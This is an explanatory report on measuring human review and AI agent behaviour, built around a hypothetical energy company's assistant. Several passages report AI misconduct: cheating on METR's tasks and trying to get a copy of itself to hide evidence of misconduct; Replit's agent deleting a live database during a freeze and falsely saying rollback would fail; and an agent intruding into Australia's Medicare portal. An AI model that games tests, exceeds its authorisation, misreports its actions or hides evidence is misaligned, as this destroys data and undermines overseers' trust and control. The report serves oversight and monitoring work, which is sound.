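Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks each legal requirement and cites the relevant passages in the case file. They tested it with 66 law students, who had more time and resources than the court's staff. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than students without it. The gains were largest for requirements that required a lot of document searching, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent.

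Citations worked better here than in the dermatology study, perhaps because they pointed directly to the evidence that answered the question. A student could open the file and see whether the date of the last payment was there, while the dermatologists had to judge whether a textbook passage applied to a particular patient. The review that cites the 223-person simulation also found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently help. The energy company should therefore show reviewers the bill and the refund rule beside the draft, rather than an explanation generated by the assistant.

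Checking takes effort even when the evidence is presented well. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on draft financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment didn't measure human attention, but a person who checks only one of the nine figures in a letter can likewise miss an error in the other eight.

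Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it didn't measure their separate effects. The traffic light also depends on the other models giving incorrect recommendations low ratings.

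Another option is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored 82 per cent and those who could use it from the start scored 85 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent.

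The AI alone did at least as well as either group, but Everett and colleagues measured average performance and planted no errors, so their result does not settle whether a reviewer is worth paying for. A reviewer who does not improve the average may still stop a rare and dangerous mistake, and only a test with wrong outputs can establish how often that happens.

Review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. The evidence as a whole gives no typical catch rate that the energy company could use, so the company has to measure its own.

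### Why approval and override rates are ambiguous

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the approval rate is the share they accept unchanged. If the energy company's reviewers reject 175 of the 10,000 drafts and change none, the approval rate is 98.25 per cent. That rate is the same whether the assistant made 175 errors and the reviewers caught them all, or it made 500 and they missed at least 325.

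A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better checking either. If the reviewers also rejected 190 correct drafts because they disliked the tone, the approval rate would fall to 96.35 per cent, but just as many wrong replies would go out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 per cent of the AI drafts they were offered. The system wrote a draft for every patient message, including the 80 per cent that received no response, so an unused draft was weak evidence that somebody had spotted an error.

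Review times give a little more information. A reviewer who approves a two-page letter in five seconds has not checked it, but one who takes five minutes may have spent the time on something else. Another approach, described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), is to record whether each defect was found during review, after review or after the output was in use. A rising share of late discoveries is a warning, although the record leaves out errors that nobody finds.

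### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, the company plants known errors among the ordinary drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. Kasneci and Kasneci list this catch rate among their indicators of real oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that AI developers measure the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It notes that no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

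The energy company plants 100 wrong drafts over a month, spread across all its reviewers and shifts. They catch 35. The 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is about 26 to 45 per cent. If 500 of the 10,000 ordinary drafts are wrong and reviewers catch these at the same rate:

errors stopped = 500 × 0.35 = 175

wrong replies sent = 500 − 175 = 325

If reviewers reject no correct drafts, the approval rate is 98.25 per cent. Given the interval for the catch rate, the number of wrong replies sent could be from about 275 to 370. Review reduces the harm, since 3.3 per cent of the replies sent are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the drafts. But a manager who saw only the approval rate could easily take it as proof that nearly all the drafts were correct.

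Repeating the test helps to explain a change in the approval rate. Suppose the rate rises to 99.3 per cent the following quarter, so reviewers now reject only 70 drafts a month. The assistant may have improved and be making 200 errors, of which 130 reach customers. Or it may still be making 500, while tired reviewers catch only 14 per cent and 430 reach customers. If reviewers caught 14 of 100 planted errors instead of 35, that would clearly suggest they were missing more errors than before. Detecting smaller changes requires more planted errors. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 35 to 25 per cent, the company would need about 330 in each test.

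The company should also count how many correct drafts its reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 100 planted errors.

A company can also use planted errors to test a change to its review process. For example, it might require half its reviewers to open the customer's bill before the approval button works. If they caught 50 of 100 planted errors and the other reviewers caught 35 of 100, the gain would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. Software can check the balances, which leaves reviewers more time to look for errors that software can't detect.

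### A blind second review

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes but not how often the assistant makes them, so the figure of 500 wrong drafts has to come from another source, such as a blind second review. In this review, experienced staff check a random sample of drafts without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample has to include rejected drafts, and the second reviewers must see each draft as the assistant wrote it.

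Suppose they check 500 drafts a month for four months. At 15 minutes each, that takes 125 hours a month. In the 2,000 drafts they find 80 errors. The first reviewers had found 35 errors in the same drafts, and 28 errors are on both lists. The first reviewers therefore caught 28 of the 80 errors that the second reviewers found, or 35 per cent. If they caught the same share of the errors that the second reviewers missed, the total is:

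35 / 0.35 = 100 errors in 2,000 drafts, or 5 per cent

That makes 500 in a month's 10,000 drafts. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two reviews are independent, but an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for another, so the lists overlap too much. With an overlap of 33 instead of 28, the estimated catch rate would rise to 41 per cent and the estimated total would fall to 85, both of which would make the company look safer than it is.

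The company should hide the first decision from the second reviewer instead of asking them to ignore it. Everett and colleagues told their AI system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. People given the same instruction might not always follow it either.

### Running the test safely

The energy company's reviewers would approve 65 of the 100 drafts with planted errors, and without a safeguard those 65 false letters would go to customers. The company should make the drafts from copies of closed complaints, so that no real customer is waiting for a reply, and mark them in a field that reviewers can't see. The software that sends letters and the software that pays refunds should both block any draft with that mark. The company should test the block before the first batch and check every day that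 the number of drafts withdrawn matches the number planted.

Staff must know that such tests take place, but not which drafts are false. If they discovered a secret test, they might reasonably stop trusting management and report fewer of their own mistakes. The results should not go into individual performance ratings, because each reviewer sees too few planted errors for a reliable score. With 14 reviewers, each would see about seven. Even if all 14 were equally good and caught 35 per cent on average, nearly a quarter would catch one or none by chance.

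Knowing about the tests may also make staff more careful. A test held for one month a year would then overstate the catch rate for the other 11 months. If the company instead plants a few errors every week, staff take the extra care all year, and the measured rate is closer to the true one.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The financial briefs in *Counting the Bandages* contained figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and transposed digits. The energy company's equivalents would be last quarter's balance, a neighbour's meter reading and a refund of £91 instead of £19. Some drafts should leave out something important, such as compensation owed to the customer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran them through several AI review systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.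 Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

The energy company can check this for its own drafts by comparing the planted errors with the real ones that the second reviewers find. If the first reviewers catch 35 per cent of the planted errors but only 15 per cent of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot, and about 425 wrong replies a month are reaching customers instead of the 325 estimated from the planted errors.

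The company should report the catch rate separately for each type of error. If the 100 planted errors were split evenly between wrong sums and wrongful refusals of compensation, reviewers might catch 30 of the wrong sums but only five of the wrongful refusals. The overall rate would still be 35 per cent, but nine out of ten wrongful refusals would get through.

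## Measuring what AI agents do

Staff at the energy company read the assistant's draft replies before they go out, but many of its refunds and payment-plan changes take effect as soon as it calls the billing system. To judge those actions, the company has to measure what the assistant did. Most teams would start by measuring how often it finished the job.

### Finished tasks and broken rules

The task completion rate is the share of tasks that an agent finishes. It is a poor safety measure because an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule, exceeding its permissions or causing an unwanted side effect. If company policy requires an employee to confirm a £300 refund and the agent pays it without asking, the task still counts as complete.

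Suppose the assistant handles 5,000 requests for refunds and payment plans a month:

| | Kept to the rules | Broke a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 4,600 | 150 | 4,750 |
| Not finished | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Total | 4,830 | 170 | 5,000 |

The assistant completed 95 per cent of its tasks, but only 92 per cent within the rules. If the company added a control that stopped the 150 tasks it completed by breaking the rules, the completion rate would fall to 92 per cent, and a manager who watched only that rate would think the assistant had got worse.

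METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon". This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

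| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. METR calls none of the figures robust. The figures also don't indicate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break a business customer's rules, because they come from a test and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions.

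The result is much better evidence about scoring. Evaluators have to decide beforehand whether an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task has succeeded. Excluding such cases also affects the results, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If the energy company dropped disputed refunds from its figures, it might likewise lose the hardest cases.

### Five measures

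An action here is one use of a tool to read or change something outside the conversation. A task is everything the agent does to handle one request. The last column gives invented results for the energy company's 5,000 tasks.

| Measure | What to count | Denominator | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside authorisation | Actions that neither company policy nor the customer's request permitted | 1,000 tasks | 200 actions, or 40 per 1,000 tasks |
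| Irreversible actions without confirmation | Irreversible actions that went ahead without the confirmation they required | Irreversible actions that required confirmation | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Access to unneeded data | Tasks in which the agent opened a record that the task did not need | All tasks | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| False reports of completion | Unfinished tasks that the agent reported as finished | Tasks that the agent reported as finished | 50 of 4,800 (1%) |
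| Time to detection | Time from an action to the first alert or person that identifies it as wrong | Detected actions outside authorisation | Median of one day |

An action is authorised if the company and the customer have allowed it, and they usually allow less than the software does. The billing system may let the assistant change any account, but a customer's request covers only her own. If the company counted only actions that the software forbids, it would find almost none, because the software blocks them. It should record blocked attempts separately, as near misses.

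The 200 unauthorised actions occurred in 170 tasks, and the company should report both numbers, since one task stuck in a loop could add dozens of actions. Tasks are also a steadier denominator than tool calls. If the average task takes five calls, 200 actions are 8 per 1,000 calls. If an update doubles the number of calls, the same 200 actions become 4 per 1,000, although customers are no safer.

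The company should test which actions are irreversible by trying to reverse some. It can restore a cancelled payment plan in a minute, but it may never recover a refund that the customer has already spent. A confirmation counts only if it came before the action and named the same amount and account. The company can separately test whether the person who confirms would notice a mistake by planting errors.

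To identify when the assistant opens data it does not need, the company has to write down what data each kind of task requires. A refund requires bills, payments and meter readings, but not usually the medical register. Opening the register unnecessarily is an intrusion even if the assistant never repeats what it contains, and the details may remain in the assistant's notes.

False reports are the easiest of the five to find because software can compare all 4,800 messages that announce a finished task, rather than a sample, with the billing system. The comparison must use the billing system's own entries, because a summary written by the assistant may repeat the error.

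Time to detection matters because the damage accumulates. A fault that wrongly cancels five payment plans a day will have affected ten customers if the company finds it after two days, and 270 if it takes 54 days. But the figure covers only the events the company has found, so better detection can make it look worse. If the company detects ten events after a day each, then searches its old records and finds five more from 60 days earlier, the average rises from 1 day to nearly 21. It is clearer to report the median with the longest time, and to separate events found by searching old records from those that the normal checks caught.

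A fall in detected violations is also ambiguous, because AI agents may be committing fewer violations or hiding more of them. OpenAI's monitoring had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, which somewhat reassured METR that the misconduct was fairly open. If later models showed far less misconduct, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The energy company can test its own monitoring by planting unauthorised actions in a copy of the billing system. If the monitoring catches 60 of 100 planted actions, and real violations are as easy to catch, the company can estimate that the 200 actions it detected in live use came from a total of about 333.

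A tool that only sorts invoices into folders hardly needs these measures. The completion rate and the number of moves that staff undo are probably enough, as long as the software prevents it from doing anything else.

### Judging the whole sequence

An agent can also break a rule through a series of steps that each look correct. Suppose a customer has £450 of credit for gas and owes £600 for electricity, which she is paying off at £50 a month. She asks the assistant to refund the credit and reduce her instalments. Company policy requires staff to confirm refunds once they total more than £200 for one customer in a month. The assistant may cancel a payment plan only when a replacement is ready. The billing software enforces neither rule and only rejects single payments above £200.

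| Step | Action | Technical result | Under company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens her account | Success | Allowed |
| 2 | Opens the medical register | Success | Not needed for this task |
| 3 | Refunds £150 | Success | Allowed |
| 4 | Refunds £150 | Success | Total is £300, so staff should have confirmed it |
| 5 | Refunds £150 | Success | Total is £450, so staff should have confirmed it |
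| 6 | Cancels her payment plan | Success | Not allowed, as no replacement is ready |
| 7 | Tells her the new plan is in place | Message sent | False |

The server logs no errors, and the customer may well rate the chat a 5. Yet the agent takes three unauthorised actions (steps 4 to 6), two of which the company may be unable to reverse. It also looks at medical data it does not need and makes a false report. Without a plan, the customer may soon get a demand for the whole £600.

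Steps 3, 4 and 5 are identical, so checking one payment at a time cannot tell the permitted refund from the other two without the running total. Step 6 would have been correct if a new plan had existed. The company therefore has to judge the task as a whole, and it should give staff a random sample of tasks to read instead of a random sample of actions.

The sequence may also extend beyond one chat. If the customer had come back on three different days and got £150 each time, the breach would have been the same. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend assessing the whole course of an interaction. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* likewise argued that when an agent moved through several computer systems while pursuing its assigned goal, the danger came from the series of actions, which a single output or benchmark score could not show.

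The chance of a violation also grows with the number of steps in a task. If 1 per cent of steps break a rule and the steps are independent, the chance that a task contains no violations is about 90 per cent for ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and about 61 per cent for 50. An agent with "99 per cent of actions within policy" could therefore break a rule in one task in ten, or four in ten, depending on the number of steps.

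People can read the whole sequence of actions for many business agents, because the sequences are short. Pan and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the deployed agents in their 2025 survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. They report that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Longer-running agents would need software to pick out the suspicious sequences, and it would miss some cases and raise false alarms, as any judge model does.

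### What the action record contains

The company already logs which versions of the model and of its own instructions were in use. To judge a sequence afterwards, staff also need a record of each action that shows whether it was permitted at that moment. For step 4, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content for step 4 |
|---|---|
| Task | A number that links all seven steps, with the customer's request in her own words |
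| Action | Refund of £150, with the receiving account and the exact time |
| Data used | Gas account balance |
| State before and after | Credit falls from £300 to £150 |
| Authorisation | Rule that allows unconfirmed refunds up to £200 a month; no confirmation on file |
| Result | Paid |
| Report | What the assistant told the customer about the refund |

Kasneci and Kasneci want every record to include the evidence the agent used, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the specific rule that authorised the action. Of these, ordinary technical logs are most likely to lack the rule. Here the rule shows the breach, because it allows £200 a month and the customer has already had £150. If the software had been required to find a valid rule before releasing the payment, it could have stopped step 4.

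The systems that carry out an agent's actions should record them, and the agent should not be able to edit the record. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI disclosed to it included some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR doesn't say how often this happened, but even a small chance of it is a good reason to prevent agents from altering the record.

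The company can check its record of the agent's actions against its bank statements. If the bank shows 3,000 refunds in a month and the record shows 2,970, 30 refunds are missing from the record. The company can also give the records of 20 random tasks to someone who wasn't involved and ask whether each action was authorised. If that person can't tell for five of the tasks, the company can't calculate a reliable violation rate. To intrude less on privacy, the record can name the fields the agent opened without copying their contents.

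### A database deletion in live use

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent. He had declared a freeze, meant to prevent any change to live systems, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

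Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. It did work, and he got the data back. Fortune's account relies largely on Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that NDTV quoted that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

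The agent was not authorised to delete the data and did not get the required confirmation. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but if Lemkin had believed the agent when it said otherwise, he might have given up data he could have restored. A count of false reports of completion would not include that statement, because the agent wasn't claiming to have finished anything. The company should therefore also count false statements about what an agent has done and whether it can be undone.

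When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates any other text. A record of the commands it ran and their results would be much better evidence.

Masad announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is a stronger safeguard than an instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. It is also easy to measure by counting the changes an agent makes to the live database during a freeze, which should be zero.

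Lemkin was experimenting, but the database was live and belonged to a business, so the case counts as an incident in business use. A few days later, the software blogger Jack Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which the coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a private user who was trying it out.

### An intrusion during a developer's test

On 18 June 2026 an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it questions about public spending on medicines in what the company called "an internal evaluation", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models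 usually have. The agent had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". A score for finding the right answer could have counted the intrusion as a success. A measure of unneeded data might have missed it, because the non-public statistics may well have been useful for answering the questions. A measure of unauthorised actions would have included it, because the website had refused the agent access.

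The documents make it possible to work out the delays. All the dates are Australian, which is why the intrusion falls on 19 June:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
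| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

The email came about 83 days after the intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives dates that are 84 days apart, 18 June for the intrusion and 10 September for the email, but the first is the American date and the second the Australian one.

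OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the intrusion and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It attributed the second delay to checking the facts. The two periods need separate measures because better monitoring shortens only the first. OpenAI found the incident when it searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Australian government had apparently not noticed the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

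OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that this had enabled the company to alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, reported by the company itself. Such an alarm also detects only behaviour that someone thought to define as unintended.

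Services Australia had not deployed the agent or agreed to the test, so the incident is poor evidence about how agents behave when businesses use them. It still matters to any organisation with a public website. Somebody else's agent could enter the energy company's customer portal, and the company's measures of its own assistant would not include it. To detect such an agent, the company would have to monitor the portal.

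### Why these cases give no rate

Neither the Replit deletion nor the Medicare intrusion shows how often agents do such things. There is no figure for how many tasks Replit's agent had carried out on live databases, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. The deletion became known because Lemkin described it publicly. Other users may have lost data and said nothing, or millions of tasks may have gone well.

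In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave a rough denominator, the billions of runs it reviewed, but these were training and evaluation runs. The rate in business use could be lower, because deployed agents have more safeguards and usually take few steps. It could also be higher for some actions, such as wrong refunds, which an agent can make only with access to somebody's money.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. If it reviewed 200 million, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5 such breaches per 100 million transcripts. This bound covers only one kind of intrusion in one country, and it holds only if the review would have recognised every case.

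The number of published incidents also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as admitting that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents in training, evaluation or deployment. Australia plans to make reporting compulsory, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). If it does, the number of known incidents will probably rise at first, even if agents behave no worse.

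## Setting thresholds and responding to incidents

The energy company could count its assistant's unauthorised refunds every month and still do nothing, because nobody has decided how many should prompt a response. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### From a measure to a decision

An incident response plan needs a threshold for acting, a named person who can restrict or stop the assistant, a fallback for customers in the meantime, and a review that leads to a change in either the assistant or the metric.

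The company should set the threshold before it sees the figures. Otherwise, good figures may outweigh a warning, as they did when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places threshold-setting in the planning stage, when an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, before analysing that risk.

Part of the energy company's plan might look like this:

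| Trigger | First action | Who decides | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household with medical equipment gets false information about a power cut | Phone the household at once, then look for the cause | Head of services for vulnerable customers | Emergency team |
| Two such cases in a month have the same cause | Stop the assistant from answering questions about power cuts | Head of services for vulnerable customers | Staffed telephone line |
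| More than 1 per cent of a week's refunds are wrong | Require staff to approve every refund | Head of billing | Staff approval |
| A model update produces a dangerous answer to one of the fixed test questions | Return to the previous version | Head of customer support | Previous version |

The first two triggers need no statistics, because one wrong answer could kill somebody. The third depends on a baseline, the rate the company normally sees. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted teams to establish baselines before setting "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review. The company could start with its telephone advisers' error rate and revise the threshold after a few months.

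### How often an alarm is wrong

Suppose the assistant has been contributing to severe harm, such as a serious injury, in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. With 200,000 conversations a month, the company expects two cases a month. The number will vary by chance, so the company sounds an alarm only when there are six or more in a month.

If the cases are independent and average m a month, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k cases:

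P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 2, the chance of five or fewer cases in a month is 98.3 per cent, so the alarm sounds falsely in about 1.7 per cent of months, or once in five years. If the true rate doubles, m becomes 4 and the chance of five or fewer cases falls to about 79 per cent, so the alarm sounds in only about 21 per cent of months. It would take four to five months on average to sound, and by then the increase would have caused about nine extra cases of severe harm.

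The alarm is much better at detecting a large jump. If the rate rose fivefold, to ten cases a month, the alarm would sound in 93 per cent of months.

The company could lower the threshold to four. The alarm would then detect a doubled rate in 57 per cent of months, but it would sound falsely in 14 per cent, or about once every seven months. Another option is to count cases over three months. The next table compares the options over a full quarter, since a monthly alarm has three chances to sound in that time:

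| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of detecting a doubled rate in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more cases in a month | 5% | 52% |
| 4 or more cases in a month | 37% | 92% |
| 11 or more cases in three months | 4% | 65% |

The longer window detects more than the first rule and gives slightly fewer false alarms, but it responds more slowly to a recent change. If the rate doubled only in the last month of the quarter, the chance of an alarm would be 18 per cent.

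The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only makes staff review the month's cases more closely, a false alarm wastes some working hours, and four is the better threshold. If it shuts down the assistant for all customers, a false alarm could leave thousands of them waiting on the phone, which is a reason to prefer six or the longer window.

Two severe harms a month are not acceptable just because they fall below the alarm threshold. The alarm only helps to detect a rise, so the company should also investigate every severe case. At 20 hours each, two cases a month would take a quarter of one person's time. If both happened because the medical register updates overnight, the company can fix that before four more people are hurt. But some investigations will find no clear cause, since no line of code determines the assistant's answers, and reading individual cases is a poor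 way to notice a general rise. A company with so few cases should rely mainly on investigating each one and use the alarm as a backup.

An alarm works better on more common events. Suppose the company normally finds five cases of wrong disconnection advice a month, most of which injure nobody. An alarm set at 11 cases a month would sound falsely in about 1.4 per cent of months. If the rate doubled, it would sound in about 42 per cent of months, twice as often as the alarm on severe harm would for the same increase.

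### When the alarm figures are misleading

These percentages depend on the number of conversations, so the threshold should rise and fall with it. At the usual rate, the company would expect three severe cases in a winter month with 300,000 conversations, and the alarm at six would sound falsely in 8 per cent of such months.

These figures are also correct only if the company finds every case. If it finds only half, it normally sees one case a month, and two when the true rate doubles. An alarm set at six cases would then detect the doubling in 1.7 per cent of months.

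Cases may not be independent either. If one wrong entry in the outage schedule misleads 40 households, the count rises by 40 although there is only one fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether repeated failures of this kind are one incident or many. The energy company can report both the number of households affected, which measures the harm, and the number of causes, which shows how many things it has to fix.

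The more measures a company tracks, the more false alarms it will get. If it tracks 20 independent measures, each with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, it will get at least one false alarm in 28 per cent of months. Sidhu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many false alarms and missed cases are tolerable, recording both, and merging duplicate alerts. They add that rules for suppressing alerts must never hide alerts in the most severe categories.

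### Who can stop the assistant

Someone with authority to stop the assistant must be available at any hour, including on public holidays, so the company needs deputies and a rota. That person should not need permission from a manager whose bonus depends on the assistant's savings. To avoid a repeat of the Post Office's cancelled review, the energy company could require anyone who overrules a stop to give written reasons and inform the board.

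Stopping the whole assistant may itself cause harm. If an adviser needs ten minutes for each of the month's 200,000 conversations, the company would need more than 200 extra full-time staff. Customers with ventilators would wait in the same queue as people with questions about their bills. If advisers took over only the 500 conversations a month about losing power, the work would take about 83 hours, half of one person's time. The company is far more likely to use a switch that turns off one topic or tool than one that turns off everything.

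The company has to build these partial switches before an incident. For example, the software could send any conversation that mentions a power cut to an adviser, or remove the assistant's permission to issue refunds. Instructing the assistant not to discuss power cuts would be a weaker control. The company should also rehearse the fallback. Five hundred conversations a month is an average of 17 a day, but a storm could bring several hundred in an evening, too many for one extra adviser to handle.

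The plan should also state what has to happen before the assistant restarts. If the company fixes the fault and then asks 300 varied questions about power cuts without getting a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. That may be good enough for £5 refunds, but it is too high for a household with a ventilator, so the company could keep an adviser on those conversations for longer.

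### What the review should change

After every alarm, the company should record whether it will change the assistant, change the measure or leave both alone, and why. Changing the assistant might mean updating the medical register every hour or limiting what the assistant can do. The measure needs to change if, for instance, a customer reported the problem before the company's checks found it.

That will probably happen often. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3 per cent of which were reported by people rather than automated monitors. These were mostly technical services with extensive monitoring, so an energy company's software is unlikely to find everything. The company needs an easy way for customers, staff and people who never used the assistant to report harm, and someone to read the reports.

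Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, and after major changes such as a model update. They also recommend that companies log and validate each recalibration. This makes it harder for someone to quietly raise a threshold to silence an inconvenient alarm. A false alarm can be a good reason to change the threshold, but the person responsible for the measure should not approve that change alone.

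### Dividing the work with the supplier

The supplier and the energy company each see part of the problem. The supplier knows when it has changed the model and may know of faults that other customers have reported. The energy company has the billing records and the outage schedule, and it hears from the customer whose power went off. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers do not know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor use and report back. Workshop participants, by contrast, complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data.

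Sharing incident reports can reveal a fault that neither the supplier nor any one customer would notice alone. Suppose ten energy companies use the same model, each normally has two severe cases a month, and an update doubles the rate for all of them. A company that sees four cases is unlikely to suspect a fault, because four or more occur by chance in one month out of seven. If all ten report their cases, the supplier will see about 40 instead of 20, an increase that would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months.

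The contract should therefore require information to flow both ways. The time limits here are only examples:

| Contract term | What the energy company should ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning, with the old version available while the company runs its tests |
| Logs | The model version and every tool call for each conversation, for as long as the company keeps its own records |
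| Incident notice | A first report within three days of detection, even if the supplier is still investigating |
| Known failures | A current list of the model's limitations and the conditions in which it fails |
| Suspension | The right to stop using the model, or one of its functions, without a penalty |

The deadline for reporting an incident should start when the supplier detects it, because OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking the facts of the Medicare intrusion before it told the agency. In return, the energy company would share its own severe cases with the supplier, with customers' details removed. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a supplier from sharing activity logs, so the two sides should agree on the format of an incident report in advance.

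A small customer may have no power to negotiate, but it can compare suppliers' standard terms and avoid giving a dangerous task to a model that can change without notice. It can also test the model every week with its own fixed set of questions, which needs no cooperation from the supplier.

### Why companies don't do this already

The most basic barrier that Rao and colleagues report is the lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Participants did not know which monitoring tools had been independently assessed, and some could not build a common system because each use of AI needed such different measures. For the same reason, an energy company can't simply copy a hospital's thresholds.

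Participants also mentioned cost, particularly for agents that carry out long tasks and for checks that need people. The energy company's checks take 290 hours a month: 42 to read the conversations about losing power, 83 to read a random sample of 1,000 conversations, 125 for the blind second review of complaint replies and 40 to investigate severe cases. That is less than two people's full-time work, and less than 1 per cent of the time advisers would need to handle all the assistant's conversations. A company with a tenth of the customers would have to read almost as large a random sample to get an equally precise estimate, so cost is a much stronger objection for a small business than for a large one.

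Skills may be harder to buy. One participant warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". Others said they didn't know which AI systems their colleagues were using, including on personal devices. If an employee at the energy company pastes a complaint into a private chatbot account, the company's measures won't include the chatbot's reply.

Competitive pressure is another obstacle. Participants described a culture of moving fast even in high-consequence fields, and said suppliers had little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers would pay for them. Companies also have little to gain from publishing their incidents, which could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Too much procedure can also cause delays, and one participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a study that was exempt from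 the usual rules on research with people.

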